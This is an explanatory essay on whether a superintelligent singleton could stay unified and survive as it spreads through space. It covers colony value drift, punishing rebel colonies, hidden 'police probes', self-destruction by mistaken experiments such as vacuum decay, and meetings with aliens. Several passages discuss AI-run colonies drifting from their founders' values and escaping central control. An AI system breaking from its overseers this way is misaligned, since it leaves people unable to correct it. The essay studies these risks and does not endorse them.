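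Colonies that waited for orders would be easier to keep united, but they could all fail from the same cause. If the centre's values drifted or somebody seized its transmitter, every colony would receive the same bad instructions.

### Why colonies might still diverge

Colonies would face different problems, including some the founders had not foreseen. If judges in two colonies agree on 99% of new questions, there is only about a 37% chance that they will agree on all of the first 100. Later rulings would build on earlier ones, so a small disagreement about what counts as a citizen could become a large one about who may vote. Neighbouring colonies could limit this by exchanging rulings every few decades, but colonies on opposite sides of the galaxy would be too far apart to do so.

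Each colony might also need to redesign its machines. Solar-powered equipment designed for use near the Sun would work badly around a dim red star, and a colony might have to train new agents to build better equipment. The centre could not test those agents before they started work.

The hardest problem is correcting a colony that has gone wrong. If the centre sends a fleet at 80% of light speed as soon as it hears of a rebellion, the fleet arrives 2.25 years after the rebellion for every light year of distance, or about 9.5 years for the nearest star. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that automated machines starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury could take the whole planet apart in 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. If a rebel colony more than about 14 light years away could do the same, it could finish its swarm before the fleet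 arrived.

A richer centre with better technology might have an advantage. Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, expects this advantage to fade. While the economy near Earth is growing or inventing quickly, more advanced forces sent later can overrun deviant colonists. Once growth and invention slow down, the colonists have the same technology as their pursuers and a head start, so distant rebels would be harder to punish.

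The philosopher Émile Torres makes a more general argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Hobbes thought people need a "Leviathan", a power strong enough to keep the peace. Torres argues that nobody could create an interstellar Leviathan, so a colonized universe would probably fall into a war of all against all. In the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, Torres concludes that settling space could make human annihilation more likely.

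This argument is strong for colonies that want different things, but weaker for colonies founded by copies of one mind, which would have less to fight about. Order also doesn't always need a central state. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* notes that social norms and informal hierarchies can be enough in some small societies. Hanson describes an extreme case in which every colonist helps to prevent its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self from changing. A neighbour five light years away could respond to a rebellion thousands of years before the centre heard about it. But colonists at the frontier would have few neighbours, and several colonies that drifted in the same way might see nothing to correct in one another.

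### Would separated copies be one singleton?

Colonies beyond one another's cosmic horizon could never affect one another. Even if they agreed about everything, they would most naturally count as separate singletons, although Bostrom allows a set of shared values to serve as a singleton.

Colonies within reach of one another could form one singleton if they shared values and could reliably stop any colony that abandoned those values. They wouldn't need a capital, since the loyal colonies could enforce the rules locally. But if they shared values and could do nothing about a colony that abandoned them, they wouldn't be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition requires the power to prevent threats.

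A singleton could also split into several without any rebellion. If it settled distant galaxies and the expansion of space later cut them off from one another, each could keep pursuing the founders' values under its own supreme authority, but the original institution would no longer rule them all.

### How quickly a regime could spread

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how a civilization could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Their main design carries a 30-gram "replicator", a payload that can build copies of itself and other machines from local materials. A fixed launcher near the Sun accelerates the probe, so it needs rockets only for braking. Solar collectors made from the planet Mercury power the launcher, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume they capture a third of the Sun's output.

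| Rocket for braking | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The launches would use all of the swarm's power during these periods. With a 500-tonne replicator, based on a conservative 1980 design, they would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journeys.

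The estimates depend heavily on how much dust the probes would meet. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for this by sending 40 probes to each galaxy. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, each of the farthest galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes by the same formula. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design.

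*Space races* examines how fast a civilization could go if speed mattered more than cost. If it turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Using half the resources for probes gives about 87% of light speed. Dust, radiation and the need to brake set further limits.

Such speeds matter for unity because a ruler might have to race a breakaway group. Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins because it can send faster probes to the same targets. A singleton should therefore win most open races, but a secret launch could surprise it.

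It could also lose by leaving nearby stars empty. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe 200 light years at 83% of light speed, which takes about 240 years. A weaker group can reach only 55% of light speed, so it would need about 360 years. But if it first spends 7 to 40 years claiming nearby resources and uses them to launch faster probes, it can arrive before its rival, in as little as 214 years. The stronger group can prevent this by claiming the nearby resources itself.

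### Fewer generations, but billions of colonies

The probes in *Eternity in six hours* fly straight to their target galaxies. Each replicator then builds its own swarm of solar collectors and sends probes to the stars around it. Nearly every reachable star would be only two or three generations of replicators from home. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this would make expansion easier to control centrally and leave much less room for the frontier selection that Hanson predicts.

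Hanson instead assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light years in one voyage, so colonists have to stop often. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 10 light years would take 10,000 generations. If each generation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its values, the chance that a colony had kept the original ones would be 99.7% after three generations but less than 1 in 20,000 after 10,000.

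Which picture is right depends mostly on how often probes fail over long distances. A ruler might also add stops. Sandberg reports that probes launched at half the speed of light could travel 86% farther if they stopped every billion years to regain speed. That would put more than six times as many galaxies within reach, but each stop would give a colony another chance to diverge.

Having few generations also doesn't remove the risk of having many colonies. If a regime settled 4.1 billion galaxies and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, about 4 million would go wrong. To have even odds that none did, the risk for each galaxy would have to be about 1 in 6 billion. These figures cover only mistakes made at the founding, and every colony would then have billions of years in which to change.

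*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) relies on earlier arguments that such expansion is feasible and focuses on what the probes should do on arrival. That may be the harder problem for a ruler, because a probe has far more to decide after it arrives than during the journey.

### Attack and defence between stars

A region is defence-dominant if holding territory there takes far fewer resources than seizing it. MacAskill thinks star systems might be defence-dominant, in which case whoever first claimed one could keep it indefinitely.

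There are good physical reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage in a war between stars. An invader must bring its forces across light years of space and then stop, while the defender has a whole star's energy nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that a fusion-powered ship braking from 80% of light speed must start out about 450,000 times as heavy as its payload, so an invader would have to launch 450 million tonnes to land 1,000 tonnes of equipment. Defenders could also scatter dust in its path. The invader would have to plan with old information, since a colony 100 light years away would look as it did a century ago.

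Even a successful invader might gain nothing. Sandberg assumes that technologically mature civilizations can turn matter into energy, so a losing defender could use up or scatter its resources before the invader took them. An invader that wanted only resources would then have no reason to attack.

But a singleton putting down a rebellion might not care about the resources. It could settle for destroying the colony, which is easier than conquering it because a weapon doesn't have to slow down to arrive. One kilogram moving at 99% of light speed carries about 130 megatons of energy, more than twice as much as the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If it came from 10 light years away, it would arrive only 37 days after the light from its launch, and a laser beam would give no warning.

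Hanson accepts that such long-range weapons might be within an attacker's means even if invasion isn't, though targets that moved unpredictably would be harder to hit. Planets can't easily dodge, but a colony could spread its computers across many small moving habitats. An attacker that missed a few might have to start again. MacAskill also points out that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone invented a way to overcome them. Whichever side had the advantage at technological maturity might keep it.

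The balance could also change as a colony grew. A 30-gram replicator that had just landed would be nearly defenceless, but within decades it might control a star's energy. To stop a rebellion by force, a ruler would need loyal forces nearby from the beginning.

Defence-dominance would protect breakaway colonies from the centre as much as it protected the centre from its colonies. Suppose an attacker needs five times the defender's resources to win. A hundred loyal systems could retake one rebel system if they were close enough to combine their forces. But once rebels held more than a sixth of the resources in a region, the loyal systems there could no longer defeat the rebels' combined forces.

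An order that could not recapture lost colonies would shrink even if its capital never fell. If each colony had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of breaking away, about 10% would be gone after a million years and 63% after 10 million. New settlements could replace them only while unclaimed space remained, and the breakaway colonies could settle that space too.

### Unity or expansion

A ruler who valued unity above all else might decide not to expand. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson imagines a strong world government that controls population growth, economic competition and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo these controls by making different choices and then outcompeting the centre. They would also lower the status of the central government's leaders.

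Hanson thinks a central government would find it very hard to control its colonies, since waiting for central approval would slow every decision. One lasting failure, in which some descendants broke free and expanded aggressively, could cancel out every success. The risk would grow with the number of colonies and the distance between them. One colony might also destroy all the others, by accident or with a weapon. He therefore expects such a government to be tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable distance.

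The ban would limit the regime to one star out of about 10^21, if the 4.1 billion galaxies within reach are roughly like the Milky Way. The regime would remain vulnerable to a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst, and it would have to find a way to survive the Sun's changes. It would also be at a disadvantage if it ever met a civilization that had expanded. Hanson suspects that rulers would give little weight to a danger that might be a billion years away.

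Enforcing the ban would become harder as the civilization got richer. Armstrong and Sandberg's solar swarm could power the 40 antimatter probes for one distant galaxy with about two millionths of a second of its output. The ruler could hardly detect an escape by looking for missing energy, so it would have to watch the factories and launchers.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a compromise in which a civilization settles only a few solar systems, close enough to communicate with a delay of a few years. The civilization would survive the loss of one star, and its parts could still compare their decisions. But a supernova or gamma-ray burst might affect several neighbouring systems at once, and anyone who escaped could settle elsewhere in the universe.

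A ruler could instead expand to keep others from expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest sending "police probes" to most of the reachable universe, where they would stay hidden unless someone tried to build something without permission. The probes would need no citizens or elections and might have to learn very little, so they should be easier to keep unchanged than full colonies. They would still have to recognize a forbidden project that its builders were trying to disguise, and stop it before the builders controlled a star. A probe strong enough to do this reliably would also be strong enough to start a rival power if its goals changed.

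## Could a world run by one superintelligence destroy itself by mistake?

A singleton whose agents stayed loyal on every planet could still destroy itself by accident. It might trust a false theory about a dangerous experiment, or pursue a goal that slowly ruined it. Rival powers sometimes limit the damage from such mistakes, but a singleton would have no rivals.

### Losing outside correction

A singleton would face no pressure from better-run neighbours, which Bostrom counts as a danger if the singleton goes bad. No other state could intervene to stop a ruinous policy, no foreign inventions would soften its effects, and the whole civilization would be harmed at once.

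Rivals also force a regime to keep learning. According to a post on the economics website Econlib (2005), totalitarian states that coexist with free ones have to expose their future leaders to outside ideas or fall dangerously behind. A singleton would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could shut those ideas out and might not notice that it had stopped learning.

Hanson thinks self-destruction is a serious danger over long periods. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood is suicidal. To reach 83, they need about 1,000 safe months in a row. A world government whose mood changed every second would need more than 10^19 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years. If power is spread out and one power destroys itself, others take over its territory and resources.

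A reader replied that governments don't switch at random between sane and self-destructive policies, because political moods shift gradually and a new one may have to last for years before its supporters control a legislature. This is a good objection to Hanson's arithmetic, but safeguards against sudden moods don't help if a government is calm but wrong about the facts.

### What greater intelligence would fix

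A superintelligence would make fewer reasoning errors than people, but it could still believe a false theory if it lacked the evidence to refute it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Nobody at the time knew about radioactivity, which produces extra heat, and Kelvin could not have discovered it by rechecking his calculation.

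Intelligence is more useful for deciding when to wait. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of destroying a regime that would otherwise last a million years, and ten more years of study would show whether it is safe. Going ahead now would shorten the regime's expected lifespan by 10,000 years, while waiting would delay the experiment by ten. A sensible ruler would wait, but only if it knew there was a danger.

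A design flaw that every copy shares is harder to deal with. A superintelligence could remove many flaws by testing itself thoroughly. But it would design the tests with the same mind it was testing, and nobody more capable would be there to notice what it had missed.

If the regime's goal is self-defeating, greater intelligence may only make things worse. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Pursuing gold more efficiently would not have saved him. Institutions make a milder version of this mistake when they turn a measure into a target, as schools do when they teach to the test.

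Heylighen argues that no computer could work out a complete formula for what is valuable, because too many things interact. Even 300 yes-or-no conditions can combine in about 10^90 ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a regime can survive without ranking every possible world correctly, as long as it recognizes and avoids the fatal ones. Heylighen also thinks that language models absorb human values from their training text, which would make them less likely to pursue one crude target.

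A self-defeating goal could also sound reasonable. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines a very capable world government that aims to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might prevent rivals from arising while cultural changes gradually shrank a comfortable population to extinction, without any single decision looking like a disaster.

### How far to trust a tiny risk

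A regime would presumably calculate the risks before it tried anything dangerous. Suppose its experts report that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

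In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a one in a million risk of catastrophe. This accounts for almost all of the true risk, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

If a regime tried one new kind of experiment every year for a million years, a one-in-a-billion risk of destroying itself each time would add up to about a 0.1% chance over the whole period. A one-in-a-million risk each time would add up to about a 63% chance.

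A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. An argument can go wrong because its theory is false, its model leaves something out, or somebody miscalculates. A superintelligence would rarely miscalculate, but it might still have a false theory or an incomplete model.

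Physicists have made this kind of mistake in a real safety assessment. Before the American particle collider RHIC started running, a study put the chance that it would produce a dangerous particle below 2 in a billion per year. The estimate took about 30 steps. If each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

The assessment turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions and have not destroyed the Earth. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the calculation and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the experiment was still very probably safe.

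Extremely small probability estimates deserve the least trust, because the chance that the reasoning behind them is flawed can be much larger than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole. Even if there was only a one in a million chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, the total risk would be one in a trillion, which is still tiny but 10^28 times larger.

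Ord and colleagues accept that their argument might be wrong. But even if there is a 90% chance that people should take the one in a billion figure at face value, the remaining 10% raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

The best protection is several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, that black holes which didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if black holes could both survive and shed their charge, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A singleton could produce thousands of such arguments, but they would be less independent if copies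 of one mind produced them all.

### Could an experiment destroy the vacuum?

Physicists describe empty space as a set of fields in a low-energy state. If an even lower state exists, ours is "metastable", like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A strong enough disturbance or a rare quantum event could push a small region into the lower state. That region would then expand at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including backup sites around other stars.

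Nobody knows for certain whether our vacuum is metastable. The answer depends mainly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) explains that, assuming the Standard Model (the accepted theory of particles) holds at extremely high energies, the vacuum is completely stable only if the top quark's mass is below about 171.5 GeV, where a proton's mass is about 0.9 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives a measured mass of 172.4 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.7 GeV. So metastability is somewhat more likely under the Standard Model, but physicists can't rule out stability. Undiscovered particles could also change the answer.

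A metastable vacuum would be very unlikely to decay by itself any time soon. *Two Cosmic Coincidences for Minimal Standard Model with General Relativity* (2017) gives a lifetime of around 10^100 years, which would make the chance of decay within a trillion years about 10^−88. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) slightly lowers earlier estimates of the lifetime, but still finds it far longer than the age of the universe.

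*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, points out that no agency could prevent natural vacuum decay, so strictly speaking no singleton could prevent every threat to itself, as Bostrom's definition requires. This hardly matters in practice on current estimates of how likely decay is, but those estimates could be wrong. According to *The Signals of Doomsday I* (2025), small black holes left over from the early universe, if they exist, might make decay likely enough to happen within the universe's present lifetime.

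A regime would have more reason to worry about causing vacuum decay than about it happening naturally. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), a survey of physicists, treats artificial decay as a separate question from metastability, because it might be impossible for any civilization to trigger decay even if the vacuum is metastable.

In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined whether particle colliders could trigger vacuum decay. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* recounts that they dismissed the danger for any foreseeable human technology, because cosmic rays already cause comparable collisions. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (2023) likewise finds that ordinary collisions are extraordinarily unlikely to trigger decay, even at very high energies. But it describes two futuristic machines that might do so. One would cross at least four sustained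 electron beams, and the other would produce a converging wave of 1,000 or more fast-moving Higgs bosons.

Cosmic rays are evidence that a machine is safe if it only reproduces conditions that already occur in nature. A superintelligence might be able to build a machine that creates conditions found nowhere in nature, and cosmic rays are much weaker evidence that such a machine would be safe. A regime could ban machines of this kind if it recognized all of them.

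### Would a galaxy of independent powers be safer?

An argument that has circulated on an online forum since 2025 is based on disasters like vacuum decay. Under this argument, a civilization that has spread to many stars will contain a huge number of independent powers, any one of which could cause a disaster that destroys the rest. Even if each is very careful, one will eventually do so by accident or on purpose.

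The argument's author personally guesses that there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible and a 20% chance that "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact, could exist and spread. The author considers hostile self-replicating machines certainly possible and guesses that there is a 75% chance they could destroy a galactic civilization. In a 2026 sequel, the author put the chance that such galaxy-wide dangers are real at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day.

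Critics replied that an advanced civilization could probably detect and destroy hostile machines before they became too powerful. They also pointed out that a civilization can't necessarily do everything that physics allows. For example, physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter.

If even one such danger is real, the arithmetic is harsh. Suppose 100 billion star systems each have a 1 in 10^15 chance per century of destroying the galaxy. Together they have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century. A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so the chance of disaster in that time is

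1 − exp(−10^11 × 10^−15 × 10^4) = 1 − exp(−1) ≈ 63%.

To get it down to 1%, each system's risk would have to be about 1 in 10^17 per century.

Settling more places does protect a civilization against local disasters. One reply to the argument combined the two effects in a simple model. In each century, each planet has a 10% chance of ruining only itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors rebuild any ruined planet, unless every planet is ruined in the same century.

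| Number of planets | Chance per century that civilization ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | About 7 in a million |
| 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 63% |

About six planets is the safest number in this model. The exact number means little because the inputs are invented, but it is plausible that a few backups are very useful and that each new independent power after that adds more danger than protection.

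This also shows a limit of Hanson's case for competition. When a society destroys itself, its neighbours can take its place and learn from its mistake, but only if the mistake doesn't destroy the rest of the galaxy too.

A singleton could reduce this danger by making every system follow the same rules, which would replace 100 billion separate decisions with one. But a mistake in that decision would apply everywhere. In the example, the independent systems together have a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per century, so a singleton would be safer only if its chance of a fatal mistake of any kind was lower. This looks achievable, since the singleton could be 100 billion times more dangerous than any one independent system and still only match their combined risk.

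The comparison depends heavily on the risk figure invented for each system. If that risk were 1 in 10^20 per century, the singleton's own risk would have to be below one in a billion. Central rules also wouldn't stop local accidents. If every system ran the same dangerous machine, each machine could fail separately, so the singleton would have to ban or limit the machines.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

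In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilization will almost certainly be devastated at some point unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them too. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying or world output falling by more than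 half for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Several of the dangers Bostrom describes would be easier for a singleton to handle. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a regime that watched everyone might stop them. If a new weapon gave a huge advantage to whichever country struck first, a singleton would have no other country to fear. It could also force billions of people to give up an activity whose small harms added up to a catastrophe, such as much worse global warming.

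A singleton would have no such advantage against a technology whose danger nobody had recognized. Bostrom's example comes from the Manhattan Project, where in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But in 1954 American scientists calculated that a bomb called Castle Bravo would explode with a force of about 6 megatons, or 8 at most. The actual force was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom suggests that humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation rather than the first.

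Suppose the scientists had instead found a 1% chance that the first test would destroy all life, and had needed ten more years to be sure. Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. A singleton would be free to wait, but this advantage applies only to risks that somebody has already identified.

The world might also need constant surveillance and a very powerful central authority to leave the semi-anarchic condition. If that authority wrongly decided that an experiment was safe, nobody else could refuse to carry it out.

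### Brilliant systems that make simple mistakes

Today's AI systems show that a mind can solve extremely hard problems and still fail at easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average success rate was only 86% when they had to answer four similar questions correctly four times each.

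Trying again barely helped OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try, and right at least once in four tries 97.9% of the time. When it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong again. Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same puzzle, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three puzzles had 11 failures in total.

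Longer reasoning reduced some kinds of mistakes much more than others. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistent success rate rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. A model that misreads a picture may reason correctly from the wrong facts, as Kelvin did.

Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary tasks. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn. Even people got about 9% of the original questions wrong. Miscounting mugs is very different from misjudging a physics experiment, and future systems may see much better. The results are weak evidence about how often a superintelligence would make a fatal mistake, but they are a good reason not to infer its reliability from its best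 achievements.

### Diversity, delay and separation

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep an internal variety of societies and regions. They could try different policies, compare the results and warn the centre when it went wrong. This would restore some of the correction that rival states provide, but only if the centre listened and didn't make everyone think alike. Giving these societies real independence also makes rebellion easier, and each one with powerful technology adds to the risk of a galaxy-wide disaster.

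A regime could therefore allow more diversity among the critics of its plans than among those who can carry them out. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team should try to assess a risk objectively while another argues against that assessment. A singleton could assign the second role to minds with different designs and training, and require their agreement before any irreversible act. Adding critics would help little if they all shared a flaw, as with the judges who interpret the founders' values.

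A regime that expected to last a million years could wait 1,000 years before a dangerous experiment and use up only 0.1% of that time. If each century of study halved the chance that the argument for the experiment's safety contained an unnoticed flaw, ten centuries would reduce that chance about a thousandfold. But the regime would have to spend the time collecting new evidence instead of rereading the old argument. It could start with small experiments that it could safely stop, and check whether its theory correctly predicted minor accidents before trusting the theory's predictions about a catastrophic one.

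Waiting can also be dangerous. A regime under attack might have only hours to act, and one whose population was slowly dying out could study the problem until it was too late. Whoever set the rules for delay would have to decide in advance which emergencies allowed an exception, and a mistaken ruler might see an emergency where there was none.

Keeping regions apart would protect them from mistakes that spread through communication. If only one region at a time received a software update or adopted a new theory, the others could watch what happened there. But only regions beyond one another's cosmic horizon would be safe from vacuum decay, and they would no longer be one singleton.

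The 2026 sequel to the galaxy argument proposes limiting how much energy and matter each region may control, so that no region could cause a galaxy-wide disaster alone. Regions could still live by different values and correct one another's smaller mistakes. But an enforcer would have to stop them from exceeding the limit or combining their resources. It would need more power than any region, so it would be the only party still able to destroy everything by mistake.

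## What would happen if it met aliens or another AI singleton?

Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be supreme only within its own reach, so the universe could contain many of them. If two came within reach of each other and neither could disarm the other, both would stop being singletons, even though neither had changed internally.

An order that lost its supremacy in this way could survive and keep its constitution, judges and territory alongside an equal power. But it would have a foreign enemy for the first time, which is one of the dangers an AI singleton was supposed to avoid.

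### Is anyone out there?

Astronomers have found no sign of aliens. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this shouldn't be surprising, even in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars. Suppose a star produces a civilization only if nine conditions all hold, and each has a 10% chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it is empty would be less than 1 in 10^43. If instead the nine chances are unknown, and each could be anything from 0 to 20%, the average is still 10%, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21% because several of the nine may be very low at once.

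The real uncertainty is much greater, since nobody knows whether life begins on most suitable planets or on almost none. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%. The low figures are based only on a search of 1,000 nearby stars that found nothing. The high figures use the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, which is strong evidence that we are alone if interstellar travel is practical.

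Aliens in the observable universe might also be too far away to meet. In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), Tristan Cook notes that we can affect only about 4.5% of the observable universe's volume, even at the speed of light. Two civilizations expanding towards each other at that speed could meet from twice as far apart, which covers eight times the volume, or 36%. If both expanded at half the speed of light, the figure would fall back to 4.5%. So if there were exactly one other civilization in the observable universe, and it set out when we did, we would probably never meet it.

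### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) predicts many more alien civilizations. It starts from "hard steps", events in evolution that would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. If evolution has to complete n hard steps, the chance that it finishes within time T is proportional to T^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times more likely to produce a civilization than one that lasts 5 billion. Some small stars live about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all civilizations should appear in the distant future, which makes humans seem strangely early.

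Hanson and colleagues explain this with "grabby" civilizations, which expand in every direction, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilizations like ours from arising there. If grabby civilizations will fill the universe fairly soon, a civilization like ours can only appear before they do.

The model has three parameters, each fitted to something people can observe:

- The power n comes from the history of life. Hard steps should be evenly spaced on average. Earth can support life for about 5.4 billion years in total. About 1.1 billion of those remain, which suggests around four hard steps, but life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests around 12. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value.
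- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from today's date. If humans might soon found one, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang is probably a fairly typical time for that to happen.
- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Slow civilizations would show up as patches much larger than the full Moon. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever have time to see them coming. Since nobody sees any patches, grabby civilizations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

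With these values, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants also expand, they will probably meet a grabby civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives two of the scenarios behind this estimate.

| Scenario | 1% chance of meeting within | 25% chance within | 75% chance within |
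|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| n = 12, three quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

An AI singleton that hoped to last a million years could almost ignore the danger of meeting aliens or another singleton, but not if it hoped to last 10 billion. If it did not expand into space, the time before such a meeting would roughly double, because only the other side would be moving.

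The physicist S. Jay Olson had already built a similar model in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015). It borrows the mathematics of phase transitions such as boiling, in which bubbles appear at random and grow until they meet. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, the nearest bubbles in this model are about a billion light years away.

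Olson also distinguishes the first wave of probes from the visible engineering that follows it. The delay between them affects how much warning a regime would get. Ignoring the expansion of space, probes launched from a billion light years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only 10 million years after the light from their launch. If the civilization's engineering took 100 million years to become visible, the probes would arrive before the regime could see anything unusual.

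### Doubts about the dates

Cook could not reproduce Hanson's conclusion, and found that the answer depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a universe contains one civilization like ours or a hundred. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence about the coin toss, because we would exist either way. Under the self-indication assumption, the universe with a hundred civilizations is a hundred times more likely, because it contains a hundred times as many observers like us.

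Under the self-indication assumption, Cook is almost certain that many grabby civilizations lie within reach of our descendants. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Hanson and colleagues implicitly use, Cook finds about an 85% chance that there are none. Planets around small, long-lived stars may be unable to support advanced life, in which case humans aren't early and there is no need for a deadline. Even when Cook started almost certain that some planets stay habitable for more than 10 billion years, the chance that we are alone was about 58%.

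The hard steps are also in doubt. Complex life may have had to wait for something predictable, such as enough oxygen in the air, rather than a series of lucky accidents. The timing of events on Earth would then be much weaker evidence about n. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that Mills and colleagues criticized the grabby model's assumption about evolution in 2025, and says that this has reduced the model's impact. The paper uses a simpler model, partly because every added assumption is another one critics can attack.

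Aliens might also be harder to see than Hanson and colleagues assume. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without using enough energy to be visible from far away. An empty-looking sky would then be evidence only against conspicuous civilizations. Quiet aliens might let life evolve around them and step in only when a civilization was about to become a rival, like the "police probes" that Armstrong and Sandberg propose. A new singleton could then meet them as soon as it launched its first starships.

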